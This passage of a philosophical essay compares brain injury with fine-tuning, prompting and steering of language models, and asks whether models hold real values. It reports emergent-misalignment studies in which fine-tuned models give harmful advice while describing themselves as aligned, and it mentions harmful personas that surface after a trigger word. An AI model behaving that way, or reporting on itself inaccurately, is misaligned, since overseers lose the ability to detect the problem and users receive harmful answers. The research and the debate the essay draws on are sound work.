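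That difference matters because a value has to last. A prompt can influence a model just as strongly for a while, but fine-tuning changes how the model tends to behave even without instructions. The new tendency isn't necessarily a value, but it meets one of the conditions for being one, which a passing response to a prompt does not.

### What altered models say about themselves

A fine-tuned model might also describe itself differently. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned six versions of Qwen 2.5 32B, each on a different kind of bad example. They asked each version 350 questions, ten times each, to measure how often it gave harmful answers. They also showed each version descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more, repeating this 150 times.

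| Training examples | Questions with at least one harmful answer in ten tries | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme-sports or bad medical advice (three models) | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The model trained on bad security advice gave harmful answers to more questions than any other model, yet it always chose the aligned description. On other tests of self-assessment, the three models that chose this description rated themselves somewhat more misaligned than the original model rated itself. Anyone who relied only on the choice between descriptions would have missed the problem, much as a doctor would miss the change in Rankin's patients by asking them only how warm they were.

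Weckauff and colleagues point out that a model can call itself misaligned without any access to its own internal states, because a model playing a malicious character can give the answer that character would give. The answer may still be accurate, since playing that character may also be why the model gives bad advice.

The researchers also showed each model one of its own answers beside an invented alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. The model trained on financial advice picked its own harmful answers 99 per cent of the time, but was no better than chance at picking its harmless ones. The model trained on insecure code picked its own harmless answers 97 per cent of the time and its harmful ones only 14 per cent. A preliminary look at the models' internal activity suggests a possible explanation. In every model, the direction linked to harmful behaviour was almost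 at right angles to the one linked to self-assessment, so training can move a model far along the first but hardly at all along the second.

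## Is brain damage more like fine-tuning a model than prompting it?

Brain damage looks more like fine-tuning than prompting because its effects last, while a prompt's effects usually end with the conversation. But a religious upbringing can also change a person for years, and it doesn't work like an injury. A fair comparison therefore needs several criteria, and it has to include other ways of changing people and models.

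### Seven questions about a change

1. Does the change work through content that the person or model processes as meaningful, or does it bypass that?
2. Does it alter stored structure (brain tissue in a person, weights in a model) or only a passing state?
3. Does it outlast the situation that produced it?
4. Does it affect conduct that has nothing to do with its cause?
5. Does it remove a capacity or concern, or redirect behaviour towards something else?
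6. Can anyone undo it?
7. Do self-descriptions change to match?

The answers in the table are rough reconstructions based on typical cases, and individual patients and models can differ. "Deleted weights" means that engineers have set some of a model's stored numbers to zero.

| Change | Works through content? | Alters stored structure? | Outlasts the situation? | Reaches unrelated conduct? | Removes or redirects? | Can anyone undo it? | Does self-description follow? |
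|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person: injury or stroke | No | Yes | Yes | Often | Mostly removes | Rarely in full | Sometimes |
| Person: frontotemporal dementia | No | Yes | Yes, and worsens | Often | Mostly removes | No | Often not |
| Person: dopamine drug | No | Mostly a passing state | Fades after the drug stops | Sometimes | Redirects | Usually | Varies |
| Person: brain stimulation | No | Mostly a passing state | Until the current stops | Sometimes | Redirects | Usually | Varies |
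| Person: upbringing | Largely | Yes | Yes | Yes | Builds and redirects | Slowly, in part | Usually |
| Person: argument | Yes | Slightly | Sometimes | Sometimes | Redirects | Yes, by argument | Usually |
| Model: deleted weights | No | Yes | Yes | Depends on the weights | Removes | Yes, from a copy | Unclear |
| Model: fine-tuning | Partly | Yes | Yes | Often | Mostly redirects | Yes | Sometimes |
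| Model: steering | No | No | No | Often | Redirects or suppresses | Yes, at once | Sometimes |
| Model: prompt | Yes | No | Not usually | Sometimes | Redirects | Yes | Often |

Brain injury and fine-tuning both make lasting changes to a system's structure, often with broad effects. They differ in the content of the change, how reversible it is, and whether anything is lost. Deleting a model's weights is more like an injury than fine-tuning is, and steering its activations is like brain stimulation.

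### Why fine-tuning looks like an injury

One reason to compare brain damage to fine-tuning is that the change lasts. When Sourati and colleagues specialised their models, the prompted versions stayed specialised only while the instruction was in the text, whereas the fine-tuned versions needed no instruction. Similarly, E.V.R.'s mismanagement of his money didn't depend on reminders.

Brain damage and fine-tuning can also both change behavior in many areas while leaving general ability intact. E.V.R.'s surgery affected his marriage as well as his finances, but his intelligence stayed superior. A model fine-tuned on bad car advice may suggest robbing a bank while still writing fluent English.

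Brain damage is like fine-tuning in that the patient can't refuse the injury and the model can't refuse the training. Nobody asks a model's permission before prompting it either, but the model can refuse a request in a prompt, as assistants often do with harmful ones. A training step changes the weights whether or not the model would have refused the same request in conversation.

The breadth of value change after brain damage is weaker evidence that the damage resembles fine-tuning, because prompts can also have broad effects without changing the weights. *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025) used questionnaire answers to map how a model's values influence one another. Telling the model to play a role directly influenced more values than steering a single internal feature did.

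Some prompted changes are shallow, however. Beckmann and Butlin describe research in which an assistant playing Voldemort still refused harmful requests, while a model pushed more deeply into the character did not. They also cite a finding that a model is hard to steer back once a conversation has drawn it into an "evil" persona. How far a change spreads seems to depend on both which persona is active and how the model came to adopt it.

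### Fine-tuning teaches, and an injury doesn't

During fine-tuning, the model predicts each piece of an example answer, and the training program measures the error. It then adjusts each trainable weight to make the error smaller. In the simplest version, the rule is:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

The slope is how quickly the error would grow if the weight increased. If a weight is 0.50, the step size is 0.01 and the slope is 2, training subtracts 0.01 × 2 from the weight, which leaves 0.48. Training repeats this for many weights over many examples, so the result depends on what the examples contain. That is why GPT-4o became broadly misaligned when it was trained on wrong advice but not when it was trained on correct advice.

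The effect of the iron bar that went through Gage's head depended on which tissue it destroyed, not on anything he learned from it. Fine-tuning is closer to conditioning, in which someone learns new reactions from experience without being persuaded of anything. For example, a man who was violently sick after eating oysters may find them disgusting for years, even if he knows that a stomach bug was to blame.

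This objection counts against calling fine-tuning an injury, but fine-tuning may still bypass the model's judgement. The model processes the meaning of each example, but standard training has no step in which it assesses the example and decides whether to learn from it. Mele's thought experiment, in which manipulators give a kind woman a killer's values overnight, is therefore a better comparison than Gage's injury.

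### Deleting weights and adding a signal

A lesion is most like deleting some of a model's weights, since both remove structure without providing examples to learn from. This comparison also fits most of the patients with frontal damage, who seem to have stopped caring about some things rather than gained new aims.

The comparison is imperfect because engineers can usually restore deleted weights from a copy, while surgeons can't restore E.V.R.'s frontal lobes. A brain can also partly compensate for damage, as Gage's may have done, but deleted weights stay at zero unless someone retrains the model.

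Fine-tuning and brain injury may also be more alike in their results than in how they produce them. Fine-tuning on bad advice seems to bring out a villainous persona the model had already learned. A tumour could similarly release an old urge in a man, but it would do so through a loss, by weakening his restraint.

Another objection is that some fine-tuning works like brain stimulation. Engineers often train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leave the original weights fixed. In a footnote, Beckmann and Butlin point out that a simple adapter can learn to add the same signal every time the model processes a token. If the signal points in the direction of a persona, this is the same as steering. Suppose two numbers, 3 and 1, describe a toy model's activity, and the persona raises only the second. Adding the persona's direction, (0, 1), at a strength of 2 gives 3 and 3. The model's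 next word will be the same whether an adapter or a separate program added the 2.

An engineer can also detach the adapter, and the old behaviour returns. Similarly, a Dutch man stopped listening to Johnny Cash when the battery in his brain stimulator ran down. Therefore, if we know whether a signal comes from stored structure or a passing state, we can tell how long it will last, but not always what it does at a given moment.

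Few conclusions about fine-tuning in general follow from this special case, because an adapter can also respond differently to different text. Fine-tuning can leave a model with a harmful persona that appears only after a trigger word. No electrode in clinical use changes a patient's values only when he hears a certain phrase.

Brain damage is more like fine-tuning than prompting, because it lasts and gives the person nothing to consider or refuse. But a lesion is most like deleting some of a model's weights, and stimulating the brain with electrodes is most like steering the model's activations.

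### Do people have anything like a prompt?

People act differently with friends, with family and at the office, as Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) point out in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They model human decisions as pattern completion, in which a person's brain uses what has happened so far to generate a likely continuation, much as a language model does. They defend this as a useful way to explain behaviour and don't claim that it describes what people really are.

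On this view, walking into the office acts somewhat like a prompt. But a woman who has an argument at work remembers it at home, and forming that memory changed her brain. After an ordinary prompt, a model starts its next conversation with no memory of the last one. The closest human case would be someone with severe amnesia, who could lose his temper in an argument and meet the same person an hour later without remembering it.

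The gap is narrower within a single conversation. Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment on a conversation that had led a model to present itself as conscious. They left the text unchanged and edited only the internal activity stored from the model's own earlier replies. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten tries before the edit and a "language model" in all ten afterwards. These preliminary results suggest that a prompted persona persists partly through something like a short-term memory, and not through the text alone.

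Fine-tuning matches Gage's injury in how long the change lasts, but a persona shift during a conversation matches it better in what the individual remembers. Beckmann and Butlin compare Gage with a model whose persona changes during a conversation because both keep access to what came before. A model that engineers fine-tune between conversations normally starts the next one with no record of the earlier ones. In practice, the effects of fine-tuning and prompting can also be hard to tell apart. Some chatbots store notes about a user and add them to later prompts, so a conversation's effects can last without any change to the weights.

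### If someone can change your values, were they ever real?

Some people take the ease with which models change as a sign that they have no real values. In its most general form, the argument has two premises:

1. If other people can change what a system appears to value, the system has no real values.
2. Engineers and users can change what a language model appears to value.

It would follow that language models have no real values. This version of the argument is a reconstruction, and published claims tend to be narrower. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* holds that a model doesn't show genuine personality traits if it secretly changes its basic objectives mid-conversation, however consistent it sounds. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) ask whether models have anything like the commitments that anchor a person's worldview and usually survive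 attempts to debunk them.

Cases of brain damage refute the first premise. J.S.'s violence after his injury is no reason to think his earlier gentleness was fake. This reply is also a reconstruction, but the human cases make it hard to reject. If the premise were true, no human would have real values, since some brain injuries could change anyone's.

How easily values can be changed does not seem to matter here, though a defender of the argument might point out that engineers can change a model deliberately and whenever they like, whereas brain injuries are rare accidents. If surgeons invented a switch that could turn off anyone's compassion, people it had never been used on would still care about others as much as before.

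The reply doesn't show that models have values. An engineer can change the temperature at which a thermostat turns on the heating, and nobody thinks the thermostat cares about warmth. Values also involve feelings, and evidence that a model's behaviour lasts can't show that it feels anything. The comparison with brain damage removes only one of the reasons for denying that models have values.

### Changing on mere words

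The narrower objection is harder to answer. J.S. started hitting nurses only after a serious head injury, while a few paragraphs of text may be enough to make a model abandon its apparent commitments.

There is some evidence that the beliefs a model expresses can shift during ordinary use, without any change to its weights. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary by the researchers themselves, reports such shifts as a conversation grows longer or the model reads more text, even when nobody is trying to trick it.

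*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) examines whether a model's answers come from a stable core of values or are just randomly generated language. It found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave unstable answers when asked repeatedly which emoji fitted a tweet, even with settings meant to limit randomness. Both were highly consistent on mathematical reasoning. Choosing emoji is a weak test of values, because a kind person might also pick a different emoji on a different day. Both models were also old by 2026. A better test would be whether a model that refuses to help a poisoner keeps refusing.

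Words can change people's values too, often for the better. If a woman stops eating meat after reading about slaughterhouses, few people would doubt that her new values are real. Similarly, it counts in a model's favour if it changes its position because someone gave it a good reason. It is worrying when a model changes its position because someone flattered it, kept repeating the same point, or told it to play someone else.

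Even then, a model can play a part without changing its values, just as an actor can play Iago without adopting his. The assistant that refused harmful requests while playing Voldemort seems to have kept some of its own values. Beckmann and Butlin describe a proposal by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman that fits such cases. Goldstein and Lederman attribute desires to a model running a conversation when doing so predicts its behaviour well. On their account, the model tends to want to be helpful, honest and harmless, and a prompt such as an instruction to talk like a pirate adds a new goal without removing the old ones.

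That account works less well when a conversation overturns the assistant's values. A few harmful examples sometimes did this to Gemini, but not to several other models. The narrower charge therefore has to be settled separately for each model, by testing how much pressure its apparent values withstand and whether they return when the pressure stops. Showing that models in general are changeable doesn't settle it.

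Whether a value counts as fleeting also depends on what it belongs to. If it belongs to the model, which takes part in many conversations at once, then a value that appears in only one of them is fleeting. But if it belongs to something that exists only for one conversation, a value present from the first message to the last lasts as long as the thing that holds it.

### Is a fine-tuned model a new individual?

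In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to a "quasi-agent", a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation thread. He describes it as having quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which lets him discuss a model's apparent mind without assuming it is like ours. Beckmann and Butlin favour a slightly different candidate, the virtual instance, which is one model running one conversation on whatever hardware is available. They also introduce two views that give personas a larger role.

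The table compares these views with the simplest one, that the individual is the model itself. The last column applies each view to fine-tuning, which Beckmann and Butlin don't discuss directly.

| View | What counts as one individual | The persona changes in mid-conversation | A fine-tuned version takes over in mid-conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A network with a particular set of weights | Same individual | New individual |
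| Virtual instance | One model running one conversation | Same individual | New individual |
| Thread | One conversation, whichever models run it | Same individual | Same individual |
| Instance-persona | One persona within one running conversation | New individual | New individual |
| Model-persona | One persona across all of a model's conversations | New individual | New, if the fine-tuned version counts as another model |

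The model view, which defines the individual by its particular weights, gives the least plausible answer about fine-tuning. It implies that training a model to write like a pirate replaces it with a different individual, even if nothing else about it changes.

Beckmann and Butlin treat a switch to a different model as a switch to a different mind, because the new model can't use the internal activity that the old one stored. In their example, Anthropic's model Claude had to write a line rhyming with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it represented the line's last word, "rabbit", before it began writing the line. A different model taking over halfway would have to rebuild the plan from the text, and might end the line with "habit". They admit this may not settle the matter, since brain surgery could conceivably replace someone's mental states just as abruptly. A lightly fine-tuned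 version of the model would also probably rebuild nearly the same plan, so it is unclear how much training it takes to produce a new individual.

Engineers usually fine-tune a model before a conversation starts. On the virtual instance view, each conversation involves a new individual, so this fine-tuning wouldn't alter anyone who already existed. It would be more like changing the genes of children not yet conceived than injuring Gage. The comparison with brain damage works only if the same individual exists before and after the change, and only some of these views imply that.

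On the model-persona view, a persona can arguably return after being lost. Beckmann and Butlin imagine a user who becomes attached to a persona called Aura, loses the account, and gets the same model to adopt that persona again. It seems natural to say that the user has found Aura again. Similarly, fine-tuning a model on bad advice might bring out a villainous persona that was already there, and retraining it might bring back the assistant. But this only makes sense if personas have real boundaries, and the evidence for that is still partial.

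### When a companion turns cold

People who use chatbots as companions already react to changes like these. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind Replika, a companion app, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company then removed erotic role play for all users, and companions that had flirted the day before now replied "let's change the subject".

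De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts from Reddit forums about the app. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the update to 141 afterwards, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. The researchers read 100 of the posts their software had classed as sad. Sixty linked the sadness to changes in the companion, and 40 to losing it altogether.

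De Freitas and colleagues then asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. In one version, the companion behaved as before, and in another, it lost interest in deep conversation and rejected attempts to spend time together. Some participants were told they could switch back to the old version. Among them, the cold companion scored 70 out of 100 for a break in identity, compared with 23 for the unchanged one.

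The option to switch back lowered average expected grief over a cold companion from 51 to 39. Users also saw less of a break in identity when they could get the old companion back, perhaps because they thought of it as temporarily missing rather than gone.

Improvements can disrupt identity as well. In a further experiment with 302 users, the researchers described companions that had become more capable:

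| After the update, the companion | Break in identity (0–100) | Grief (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Is unchanged | 18 | 14 |
| Understands language much better | 46 | 21 |
| Talks to over 8,000 other users and loves over 600 of them | 57 | 40 |

The companion with better language skills scored fairly high for a break in identity but caused little grief. We would expect more grief if users had thought a stranger had replaced their companion, so they may have meant only that it had changed a lot. Asking how many companions the story involved, as Schwenkler and colleagues did with people in the Phineas story, would help to tell these meanings apart. The experiment also can't show whether moral improvement preserves identity better than moral decline, because understanding language isn't a moral trait.

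Users respond to what a chatbot does, and usually can't see how its makers changed it. Replika's company may have adjusted the app's filters several times after the first update. A companion that turns cold because of a filter looks the same to its user as one that turns cold because of fine-tuning, so these reactions don't reveal whether people think a change of weights matters.

OpenAI's switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is a clearer case of one model replacing another. When the company introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users, but restored it within days, after protests. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) records GPT-4o's final removal from ChatGPT in February 2026, 641 days after its release.

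Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from the first protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o, for example as a friend or companion, and 13 per cent were about depending on it for work. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". The posts came from only 381 accounts, and Lai warns that people may exaggerate their grief for an audience.

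The student was right that a different model was answering. But relatives of brain-damaged patients also call the patient a stranger, even though it is the same person, so her remark doesn't show that she thought one individual had replaced another. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests reading the protests as grief over a broken attachment. Many users also complained that OpenAI had taken away a choice, and they could be angry about that without any view on whether GPT-4o had been someone.
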